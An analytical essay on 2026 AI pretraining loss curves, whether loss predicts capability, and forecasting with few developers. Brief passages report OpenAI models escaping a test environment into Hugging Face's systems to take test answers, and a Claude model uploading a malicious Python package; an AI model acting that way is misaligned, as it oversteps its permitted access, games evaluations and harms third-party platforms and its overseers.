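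### Two years of stored-up improvements

In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that METR should have included a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then several delayed improvements arrived together. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

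gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually put the length of the largest runs at three to four months. OpenAI could therefore have solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and then used its spare chips for a few larger runs, some of them overlapping. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat".

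Nesov's analysis of OpenAI's models supports the idea of a stall. He thinks that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning model o3 all came from the same original pretraining run. His evidence includes a chart of the models' accuracy on different dates, in which most of these models share a dip in late 2023. If he is right, OpenAI kept building on one base model from GPT-4o's release in May 2024 to GPT-5.1's in November 2025, which would help explain why the loss stayed nearly flat.

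The reception of GPT-4.5 helps explain why. Epoch AI's Josh You, quoted in Transformer, believes OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster". But on thezvi's reading of the chart, GPT-4.5 has about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year later. So OpenAI could reach a much lower loss in early 2025 when it was willing to pay for it.

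OpenAI released Spud as GPT-5.5 and charged $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, compared with $75 and $150 for GPT-4.5. Newer chips and different profit margins could explain some of the difference. But OpenAI had probably also found a way to reach the same loss with a model that cost much less to run, as gw's explanation requires.

The stored-up improvements don't explain everything, however. thezvi sees pretraining improve from GPT-5.3 onward, two releases before Spud. Nesov first thought that GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 used the same pretraining as GPT-5.2, but later suggested that OpenAI had at least updated their mid-training, an extra stage that continues pretraining on newer or better data. The start of the break may therefore come partly from this update, which takes less compute than a new pretraining run. The loss also kept falling well after Spud, through GPT-6.2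 to the unreleased internal model.

### Larger runs

Larger models probably account for part of that later fall. Nesov guesses that GPT-5 had about 600 billion parameters and that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had 10 to 20 trillion. He thinks model size probably grew faster in the year to September 2026 than it ever had before or ever will again.

New hardware made models of this size practical to sell. A large model runs efficiently only if it fits in the combined memory of a group of closely connected chips. By Nesov's figures, such a group has 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes in Nvidia's older servers and 14 to 20 terabytes in its newer NVL72 racks. When Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were the largest flagship models, he wrote that too few of these racks existed for OpenAI to serve a model of similar size, but that OpenAI would catch up for a time in 2026.

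OpenAI's loss fell by 0.15, which is probably more than extra compute would have achieved with the same methods. Nesov estimates about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 10^27 for the large models of 2026, a fiftyfold increase. In the Chinchilla formula, that increase lowers the loss by about 0.06 with the published constants and 0.04 with the corrected ones. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI tests on code, which may respond more strongly to compute than the text DeepMind used, and Nesov has overestimated training compute before. Still, better methods or data probably produced much of the improvement.

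A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus argued that loss is a better measure than compute for agreements to slow AI development, because much of the acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Tenobrus was speaking personally, in a comment that thezvi quotes.

### AI's contribution to the research

Some of the better methods may have come from AI itself. Huxiu's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that researchers traced a key insight in GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining to discussions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Another person said that an idea for an algorithm worked only after Codex suggested a change. Among research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that OpenAI's agents completed unaided rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October 2026.

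AI agents may be especially well suited to improving data. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in data are the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error. An agent can train small models on different data and compare the results. If better data is still the largest source of progress, even agents without much originality could speed up pretraining.

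But the timing fits the later models better than the start of the break. Nesov lists GPT-5.5's knowledge cutoff as December 1, 2025, so OpenAI probably chose most of the model's methods around then or soon after. Even in March 2026, OpenAI's agents failed more than three quarters of the research tasks. METR's guess that AI caused most of a recent speed-up concerns Anthropic, not OpenAI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, seems to expect the largest effect in the future. According to overfeed.news's summary of his post, he wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

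### The shape of Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on December 4, 2026, is a partial check on these explanations. METR soon added a comparison to its own analysis and, according to Techkoll, found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. The companies use different test data, so only the shapes of the curves can be meaningfully compared, not the loss values.

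The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic before 2026 supports gw's explanation. Anthropic's steady progress suggests that pretraining still worked for some companies and that the stall was specific to OpenAI. A company that had not stalled would also have fewer stored-up improvements to release, so if gw is right, Anthropic's bend in 2026 should be milder.

However, neither a backlog at OpenAI nor a fault in its test files can explain why Anthropic's loss began falling faster. If the bend in Anthropic's curve is real, it had some other cause. Larger models are an obvious candidate, since Anthropic moved from its Opus models to the bigger Mythos and Fable models in the same year, and help from AI is another. But the bend is too faint to settle much.

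The most plausible explanation is that OpenAI's stall made the years before 2026 look unusually slow, and that a backlog of improvements and larger models then lowered the loss quickly. AI probably helped with the later models, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much. Losses from 2027 should help separate these causes, because a backlog eventually runs out. If OpenAI's loss is still falling by about 0.15 a year at the end of 2027, the backlog of improvements can't be the main reason.

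### Whether chip counts could have dated the break

A forecaster who tracked only the growth in OpenAI's chips would have expected progress too early. The company's data center power roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, yet the loss of its new models barely changed for most of that time. The forecaster would have been right about GPT-4.5 but wrong about GPT-5, because OpenAI went back to an older, smaller base model for GPT-5.

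Nesov came closer by asking what particular machines could do. In early 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would have 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200s by that summer and 64,000 by the end of 2026. Nesov concluded, correctly, that OpenAI probably would not release a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute in 2025 and would use the name GPT-5 for something else. But he and his readers disagreed about how much hardware Bloomberg meant. "GB200" can refer to a unit with two chips, and one reader calculated that 16,000 such units would equal about 80,000 H100s.

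His later prediction that OpenAI would catch up in model size for a time in 2026 was also broadly right. So a careful observer of hardware could have expected OpenAI to have a larger model with a lower loss that year. But the observer could not have predicted February from the hardware, because the month depended on when OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, updated its data and finished a new base model. Knowledge cutoffs and prices helped outsiders work out which models were new, but only after OpenAI had released them. Brockman's remark about Spud came at about the same time as the break, and OpenAI did not publish the losses until nine months later.

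Hardware is more useful for predicting slow changes over several years. Nesov estimates that the compute in the largest training runs has recently grown about 14-fold every two years, largely because companies spent more. If spending stopped growing, cheaper chips alone would provide only about 2.2 times more compute in two years. That is about a third of the earlier pace on a logarithmic scale, so added compute would reduce loss at most about a third as fast as before. Algorithmic progress could easily outweigh this slowdown. At Ho and colleagues' rate of sixfold a year, it would multiply effective compute by 36 over the same two years.

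## Whether loss predicts what a model can do

A forecaster who had known every loss on OpenAI's chart in advance would still have had to work out what the models could do because, contrary to the fourth premise, pretraining loss doesn't fix a model's abilities. Among models that went through similar later training, a lower loss usually comes with higher scores. But OpenAI has released models with almost the same loss whose scores on a capability index differ by more than 20 points, equivalent to over a year of progress at the frontier.

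### Pachocki's milestones

Pachocki supports the idea that loss predicts ability by linking particular abilities to particular losses. According to overfeed.news, he reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76, well below GPT-4's 0.91, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. 机器之心 lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.761 and an unreleased OpenAI model from November 2026 at 0.732, so OpenAI was already about halfway from 0.76 to 0.70.

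The trend in loss gives an estimate of when OpenAI will reach the window. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, the rate Cotra and Denain found for 2026, OpenAI will reach 0.70 around February 2027 and 0.68 about six weeks later. At the pre-2026 rate, it would reach 0.70 in the spring of 2028 and 0.68 in 2029.

机器之心 summarizes Pachocki's reasons for preferring loss to benchmarks. Loss is a single number that covers a broad range of abilities, and it does not reach a maximum score as benchmarks do. It is available before the reinforcement learning stage, when some of the risks arise. It might also warn of abilities that nobody has tested for yet. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) describes the appeal as knowing that a model has crossed a threshold before trying it on any specific task.

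Small differences in loss also add up over long texts. A model with loss L gives a typical passage of n tokens a probability of about

e^(−n × L)

Lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 therefore makes a typical 100-token passage of OpenAI's code about 3 million (e^15) times as probable. A model that predicts long passages so much better must have learned something about how the code works. But the loss is an average over every token, so we cannot tell from it what the model learned.

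Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, made this objection when OpenAI published the chart. In a post that thezvi quotes, he wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would fall where on its vertical axis. The mathematics milestone supports his objection, since Pachocki named 0.76 only after a model with that loss had produced the results. The window from 0.70 to 0.68 is a real forecast, but it doesn't specify any abilities. If a model with a loss of 0.69 is excellent at designing drugs but no better at running a company, Pachocki's forecast will look correct, but it won't have helped anyone prepare for either result.

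### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had argued for years about whether loss predicts what a model can do before OpenAI published its losses. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) pointed out that loss falls smoothly as models grow, while particular abilities can arrive suddenly. One example was three-digit addition in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Versions with up to 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8 percent, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80 percent.

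Later that year, Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They also noticed that on some tasks, as models grew, they assigned more probability to the right answers long before their accuracy rose above chance. In their view, this still did not show at what size accuracy would rise sharply.

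Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that abilities often seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score the answers. If a model has the same chance p of getting each of a task's ten steps right, and a single mistake ruins the result, its chance of completing the task is p^10.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of completing all ten |
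|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 60 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 70 percent | 3 percent |
| 80 percent | 11 percent |
| 90 percent | 35 percent |
| 95 percent | 60 percent |

As the model's accuracy per step rises steadily from 50 to 80 percent, someone who checks only the final answers still sees it fail nearly every time. A smaller improvement, from 80 to 95 percent, then raises the share of correct final answers from 11 to 60 percent.

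Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic, giving partial credit for answers that were nearly right, and most of the sudden gains became gradual. They also found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. Using a similarly harsh rule, they made abilities seem to emerge in image models that nobody had thought of as having emergent abilities.

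This explains many of the surprises, but it only partly helps a forecaster. Someone who needs a model to complete all ten steps cares about the all-or-nothing score, because a program with one fatal error does not run. To predict that score, the forecaster needs to know how many steps the task has and how reliably the model performs each one, and neither can be read from the average loss.

An important skill can also depend on very few tokens. Suppose one token in 10,000 tests a certain kind of reasoning, and the model's probability for those tokens rises from 10 to 90 percent. Loss on those tokens falls by ln 9, or about 2.2, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.00022, which is less than four days of progress at the rate OpenAI's loss was falling before 2026. The loss curve would not visibly change even though the model had gained the skill.

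### Scaling laws for tasks

A forecaster can try to avoid this problem by fitting a scaling law to the task itself. OpenAI did this in the technical report that described its loss forecast for GPT-4. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. OpenAI extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate rather than the success rate itself. In the ten-step example, the logarithm of p^10 is 10 × log p, which rises gradually even when the success rate rises suddenly.

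The forecast was accurate for most of the problems OpenAI tried it on, but the company said other abilities were hard to predict. On Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether a model can judge a decision without being misled by its outcome, performance had fallen as models got larger, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Such success is less common than the GPT-4 example suggests. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on how task performance changes as loss falls, and found that only 39 percent of the tasks followed a predictable curve. On the others, performance got worse with scale, jumped suddenly, went up and down or showed no clear trend. Seemingly harmless choices, such as which text to measure the loss on, could change the pattern completely. The models were small by current standards, and tasks that look noisy at that size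 may become predictable in larger models.

Another approach replaces loss with a measure closer to the tasks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways to predict how well models work through long tasks on their own, as agents. Some predict the benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predict a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on people's comparisons of models' answers, and then use that to predict the benchmark score. Such a rating reflects everything a company did to produce the model, including reinforcement learning, so it can't be measured until the model is finished.

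### Equal losses, unequal scores

In most early work on emergence, researchers tested models trained with little or no reinforcement learning. Since 2024, reinforcement learning has become a major source of new ability, and Kaplan used OpenAI's own losses to show how much of the progress those losses don't reflect. The table gives his figures as 机器之心 reports them. AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last column adds Epoch AI's public scores as a check.

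| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

Loss values can be compared within each company but not between the two. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though its loss was only 0.002 lower. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. The public index gives nearly the same gaps, so the result doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of benchmarks.

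thezvi reads GPT-5.5's loss as about equal to GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 a score of 158.7, 21 points higher than GPT-4.5's. By that reading, 14 months of improvements raised the score with little change in the loss.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually sets a lower bound on its abilities but no upper bound. A model that predicts text well has learned a great deal, so even modest later training will give the resulting assistant a certain minimum ability. A company can add more ability by rewarding the model for solving problems, and the loss doesn't limit how much. GPT-4o's score of 127 is therefore a rough guide to the minimum for a loss of 0.904, but o3's 149 is only the best score OpenAI had achieved by then with a base model of about that quality.

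A lower bound on capability could be enough to predict a jump if loss fell so far that even the minimum was above the trend. Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o gives a rough idea of how far loss would have to fall. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower, and it scored 10 points higher without the reasoning training that o3 had. If further reductions had brought gains at the same rate, a model without that training would have needed a loss of about 0.84 to match o3. OpenAI's loss was still at about GPT-4.5's level when it released GPT-5.5, a year after o3. Two models are too few to establish the rate, but the gap is large enough that an ordinary improvement in loss would not have been enough to predict a jump.

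Loss and capability were more closely linked in Anthropic's 2026 models, because the company had already introduced reasoning training by then. In 机器之心's figures, Claude Fable 5 had a loss of 0.250 and an AECI of 169.9, while the unreleased November model had 0.225 and 186.3. Most of the models in between also scored higher when their loss was lower, but an unreleased model from August scored 1.6 points less than Claude Opus 5.5 despite having a lower loss (0.238 against 0.243).

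Similar drops in loss also came with very different gains in score. The August model's loss was 0.010 lower than that of Fable 5.1, released the same month, and its score was 1.2 points higher. The November model's loss was 0.012 lower than Fable 5.2's, and its score was 6.9 points higher. A forecaster using the rate from the first pair would have expected a gain of about 1.4 points in the second. Kaplan still considers loss a much better guide to ability than total training compute.

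### How much ability grows without lower loss

OpenAI's and Anthropic's charts contain only a few models each, and outsiders cannot measure the losses themselves. Open-weight models avoid both problems. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, measured how well their base models predicted text, and fitted a formula of this form:

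ECI = a − b × loss + 6.9 × years

The constants a and b come from the fit, and "years" is the time from a fixed starting date to the model's release. The last term means that of two models whose base models are equally good, the one released a year later will score about 6.9 points higher (95 percent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so about half of that rate (6.9 ÷ 13.3 = 52 percent) remains with loss held constant.

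Ivanov's method also addresses some of the doubts about OpenAI's chart. He corrected for the models' different tokenizers and used only text written after all their knowledge cutoffs. He measured loss on code, web pages and a mixture of other texts, and got almost the same result from each. At least for open-weight models, this gives less reason to worry that a curve based on code is misleading because companies now train more heavily on code.

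Ivanov's formula fits well, with loss and release date together accounting for 90 percent of the variation in scores. This is the best support for a version of the fourth premise. But the release date stands in for everything that improves outside pretraining, so a forecast based on it assumes that those improvements will continue at a steady pace. All 19 models were reasoning models, so the sample leaves out the change from ordinary models to reasoning models. Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI gained 22 AECI points in 11 months, or about 24 a year, with almost no change in loss. That is more than three times Ivanov's rate, and a forecaster using his formula would have missed most of the gain.

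Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, especially if companies agreed to limit pretraining and put all their effort into the other stages of training. Nostalgebraist suggests that OpenAI may also have started large-scale reinforcement learning about a year before Anthropic. If so, how quickly models improve at a fixed loss depends on the company as well as the year.

### Why the capability indices did not bend

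OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times as fast since early 2026 as it did before. If ability depended on loss alone, OpenAI's scores should have sped up by the same factor. Choosing a different scale for ability would not change this. If ability is some smooth function f of the loss L, then

yearly gain in ability = f′(L) × yearly change in loss

where f′(L) is the change in ability per unit of loss at that level. Just before and just after the break the loss is the same, so f′(L) is also the same, and the whole speed-up carries over.

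Epoch AI's scores show nothing close to such a speed-up. Its index of the best models has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. OpenAI's score rose from 142.7 with o1 in December 2024 to 153.3 with GPT-5.2 a year later, or about 11 points a year. It then reached 161.1 with GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, a rate of about 13.5 points a year, whereas even a fourfold speed-up would have meant more than 40.

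On December 5, 2026, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR published a possible explanation in a research note, which Techkoll describes. They found no matching break in Epoch AI's index or in METR's own, the METR Capability Index. They hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens. A model that gets better at this can score higher on benchmarks even if its base model hardly improves. Neither index limits how much a model writes before answering, so both kinds of progress can raise its score, while loss reflects only improvement in the base model. The balance between the two has varied over time among OpenAI's models.

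The ten-step task shows how much the second kind of progress can matter. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes the task in 11 percent of attempts. Suppose it learns to notice every mistake and retry the step once. It then fails a step only if it gets it wrong twice, which happens 4 percent of the time, so it completes the task in 66 percent of attempts (0.96^10). The model is no better at any single try and has only learned to use more tokens. Pachocki notes, as overfeed.news reports, that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps, does not reduce the model's perplexity.

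According to 机器之心, Kaplan acknowledges that OpenAI's models can complete more tasks without a chain of thought as their loss falls, a finding from the company that fits the hypothesis. Loss may therefore predict fairly well what a model can do when it must answer immediately, but much less well what it can do with hours to work.

For the hypothesis to explain the steady scores, however, gains from output tokens must have slowed about when gains from pretraining sped up. That would be a coincidence unless the two compete for the same chips and researchers, which is possible at a company returning to pretraining after a long stall. Alternatively, the indices may miss some recent progress because scores on many of their benchmarks are close to the maximum, or the change of tokenizer may have made the break in loss look sharper than it was. METR describes its notes as unfinished work that has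 had less review than its research reports. Running OpenAI's models on the same benchmarks with a small, fixed limit on output could test METR's hypothesis. If it is right, those scores should show a break in early 2026.

### If companies start to limit loss

The link between loss and ability could become weaker if companies use loss to regulate themselves. Pachocki proposes that each company stop at agreed levels of loss until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan objects that a company could easily make its loss look worse. It could change how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) falls towards the end of training, add a second training goal, or use a method that does not predict one token after another. The finished product might be just as good, and customers do not pay for a low loss. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that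 never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could be extremely capable in every other way.

A company could also obey the limit and put its effort elsewhere. Kaplan expects that a limit on pretraining would lead companies to combine smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, and perhaps to move some ordinary text prediction into that later stage. Published losses would then stay level while the models kept improving, so a forecaster who relied on the loss curve would miss the improvement. If Ivanov's estimate applied to the leading companies, progress would continue at about half its usual speed.

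## Whether having few developers makes the forecast easier or harder

The fifth premise is that a forecaster can follow every company likely to make the next jump because there are so few. Having few companies does make it easier to predict which one will get there first, but it can make the date harder to predict, because a single company's decision can move the date by weeks. Companies and governments made several such decisions in 2026, and a forecaster could not have predicted them by counting chips.

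### When the first developer finishes

The main argument that having few developers makes the forecast easier is that forecasters can watch each one more closely. A forecaster with 300 hours can give 75 to each of four companies, but only ten to each of thirty. With only four companies, each is also prominent enough that journalists, investors and hobbyists do much of the watching, whereas a delay at the twentieth-largest of thirty might never make the news.

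The case against it is that accidents at individual companies don't average out when there are only a few. A simple model gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose each of n developers will finish one leap-sized run, meaning one large enough to produce a jump, at a random time in the next 12 months. Every date is equally likely, and no developer affects another. The chance that nobody has finished by month t is

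P(no finish by month t) = (1 − t/12)^n

The first finish then has

average date = 12 ÷ (n + 1) months

standard deviation = 12 ÷ (n + 1) × √(n ÷ (n + 2)) months

The standard deviation measures how far the actual date typically falls from the average one.

| Developers | Average date of first finish | Standard deviation | Chance of guessing which company is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 months | 3.5 months | 100 percent |
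| 2 | 4.0 months | 2.8 months | 50 percent |
| 4 | 2.4 months | 2.0 months | 25 percent |
| 10 | 1.1 months | 1.0 month | 10 percent |
| 30 | 0.4 months | 0.4 months | 3 percent |

The table shows a trade-off between predicting the date of the next leap and predicting which company will make it. With thirty developers, one is almost certain to finish early, so the date is easy to predict but the company is hard to guess. Reducing the number to four makes the company easier to guess and the date about five times as uncertain. The inputs are illustrative, since real developers don't finish at random and nobody knows that each will finish a leap-sized run within a year.

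A single delay also matters more when there are fewer developers. If one of thirty developers postpones its run by six weeks, the average date on which the first run finishes is about nine hours later. With four developers, the same delay makes it about eight days later, and with only one, the full six weeks.

Real developers are also unequal. If 26 of the thirty are half a year behind the other four, they will seldom finish first, and the date of the first finish will be nearly as uncertain as it would be with only four developers. The situation in late 2026 was closer to this, with three companies having the strongest public models and the best open-weight models several months behind. If one company is two months ahead of everyone else, a six-week delay at that company delays the first finish by six weeks, however many others are trying.

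### How much close watching helps

Following each company closely can make up for the small number of developers. Suppose a forecaster narrows the window for all four developers from twelve months to the same three months. The standard deviation shrinks in proportion, from 2.0 months to 0.5, which is almost as good as having thirty developers and knowing nothing about them. Narrowing the window to about ten weeks would match the result for thirty developers.

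Outsiders would find it hard to get that close. Anthropic's next run is easier to forecast than most, because the company has announced roughly when it will start. But even using Nesov's guess about its size, the run could end anywhere from mid-March to late July 2027, a window of about four months, depending on how much of one campus Anthropic uses.

An employee can forecast a much narrower window, but only for their own company. Suppose an employee at one of the four developers knows that its run will finish exactly at the end of month six. If the other three still finish at random times in the year, the chance that at least one of them finishes earlier is 1 − 0.5^3, or 88 percent. Inside knowledge of one company therefore doesn't help much in predicting the industry's first jump.

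### When something stops everyone

So far, the model has treated the developers as independent, which makes the forecast look safer than it is. Suppose now that each of four developers has a 60 percent chance of finishing a leap-sized run within the year. The chance that none of them does is 0.4^4, or 2.6 percent. If there is also a 10 percent chance that something stops all four, the chance of no finish becomes

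0.10 + 0.90 × 0.026 ≈ 12 percent

These inputs are also illustrative. With them, a forecaster who left out the shared shock would estimate the chance of a year with no finished frontier training run at about a fifth of its correct value.

| Developers | Chance of no finish, independent | With a 10 percent shared shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 percent | 46 percent |
| 4 | 2.6 percent | 12 percent |
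| 30 | Almost zero | 10 percent |

Adding developers can't bring the last column below 10 percent. A shared delay has a similar effect on the date. If there is an even chance that everyone loses six weeks, the standard deviation doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 months for thirty developers and rises from 0.5 to 0.9 months for the four closely watched developers. Watching each company's own progress doesn't protect against this, so the forecaster also has to watch for the causes of shared delays.

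The few leading developers have a lot in common, so a single problem could delay several of them at once, which would be less likely with thirty companies in a dozen countries. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, now rent computing power from some of the same suppliers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI signed cloud deals with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026, and those two were already Anthropic's main suppliers. A long delay in either supplier's new data centers could hold up both developers.

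The leading companies can also run into the same danger at about the same time because their models have similar abilities. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) mentions recent AI security breaches involving OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Gangwar (2026) recalls in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python software.

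In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) wrote that the frontier seemed "sort of paused" by mid-August. He compared this to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, except that the AI companies had no formal agreement. He thought the companies might be frightened by what they were seeing, but he also listed less flattering explanations, such as wanting to keep smaller rivals out, cutting spending before going public, or having run out of computing capacity. A forecaster would need to know the reason, since a chip shortage and a safety problem would end at different times.

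### OpenAI's pause

The clearest case that summer was Astra, which OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. According to *突发！OpenAI下一代模型Astra项目生变* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, OpenAI announced the model on August 2, along with ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science from an internal version. Within a week it had paused some of the work on Astra, which had turned out to be much better at cybersecurity tasks.

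OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, gave two reasons for concern. The first was preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework, at which a model could attack well-defended critical systems without human help. The second was an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to 智东西, several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, got into Hugging Face's systems and took the answers to their test from a database there.

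The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run had still not restarted, and the company was using smaller runs to test its safeguards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that confidence in safety would increasingly determine how fast AI develops.

Anyone who read this statement on August 19 had good reason to push back their forecast for Astra's release by months. But OpenAI began a phased release on September 3 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*), 16 days after the statement and less than five weeks after the first announcement. The released version may no longer have needed the paused runs, in which case the pause may have delayed a later model instead. A forecaster could have read every OpenAI statement on the day it came out and still predicted the release date badly.

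### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining was hard to foresee for a different reason: the company had suggested it would not act alone. In June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged*, Anthropic said it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, arguing that a halt by one company would only change who was in the lead. Five months later, it delayed its next model without waiting for rivals to do the same.

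A better warning came in September, when Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. Even then, he proposed that industry and democratic governments govern the pace together. Outsiders learned of Anthropic's own delay on November 30, when it was already too late for the planned November start.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models). That change might last longer than the six-week delay, and losing those employees could slow the next model even after the run begins. But the chips that would have been used for pretraining in December can run experiments instead, which might improve the run.

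The delay may have changed the schedule less than it seems to. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to spend its compute on their later training anyway. Outsiders couldn't distinguish this from a deliberate pause, because the chips would be busy in both cases. Another commenter thought that a false claim this public would bring out a whistleblower. That seems a fair reason to believe that Anthropic did delay the run, but a forecaster still wouldn't know when the model would otherwise have appeared.

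A developer's past behaviour is only a rough guide to its next decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a choice by pressures that are not obvious. A forecaster could treat such choices as noise if there were thirty developers, but with only four has to guess what a handful of executives will do.

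### Governments and release dates

A government can change the plans of every developer in its country at once. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) covers both events and treats the result as licensing in practice.

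These interventions changed when people could use the models, but the training runs were already over. The withdrawal would not have affected the accuracy of a forecast of when Anthropic would finish its models, but it would have made a forecast of what customers could use on June 20 wrong, however much the forecaster knew about the company's chips or methods.

Advance access is easier to allow for. An executive order from the same month called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. If every company waited exactly 30 days, a forecaster would add 30 days to the date. If the wait were equally likely to be any length from zero to 30 days, its standard deviation would be about nine days. The real effect on the release date could be smaller, because companies can run their own safety tests during the wait.

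Early access would make the fifth premise largely true for officials. They would see each finished model up to a month before the public, and they could examine every one because only a few companies are on the list. By August the White House was planning to vet frontier models before wide release, according to Siegler, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body to test models across the industry. Either arrangement would give some people outside the companies a reliable short-term forecast, but only after a company had trained the model.

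### When computing power changes hands

With few developers, one contract can also change which of them can attempt the largest runs. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic had agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic would pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on compute in all of 2025.

Colossus 1 alone accounted for nearly half of the 620,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates xAI had at the end of 2025. At 40 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers, it could perform about 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Moving it from one company to the other changes the largest 100-day run each could attempt with its end-of-2025 chips:

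| Developer | Before the rental | After the rental |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Anthropic | 4.1 × 10^27 FLOP | 5.1 × 10^27 FLOP |

The figures exclude the part of Colossus 2 that Anthropic rented and everything the two companies added during 2026. xAI was planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, so it still had a chance of doing a very large training run.

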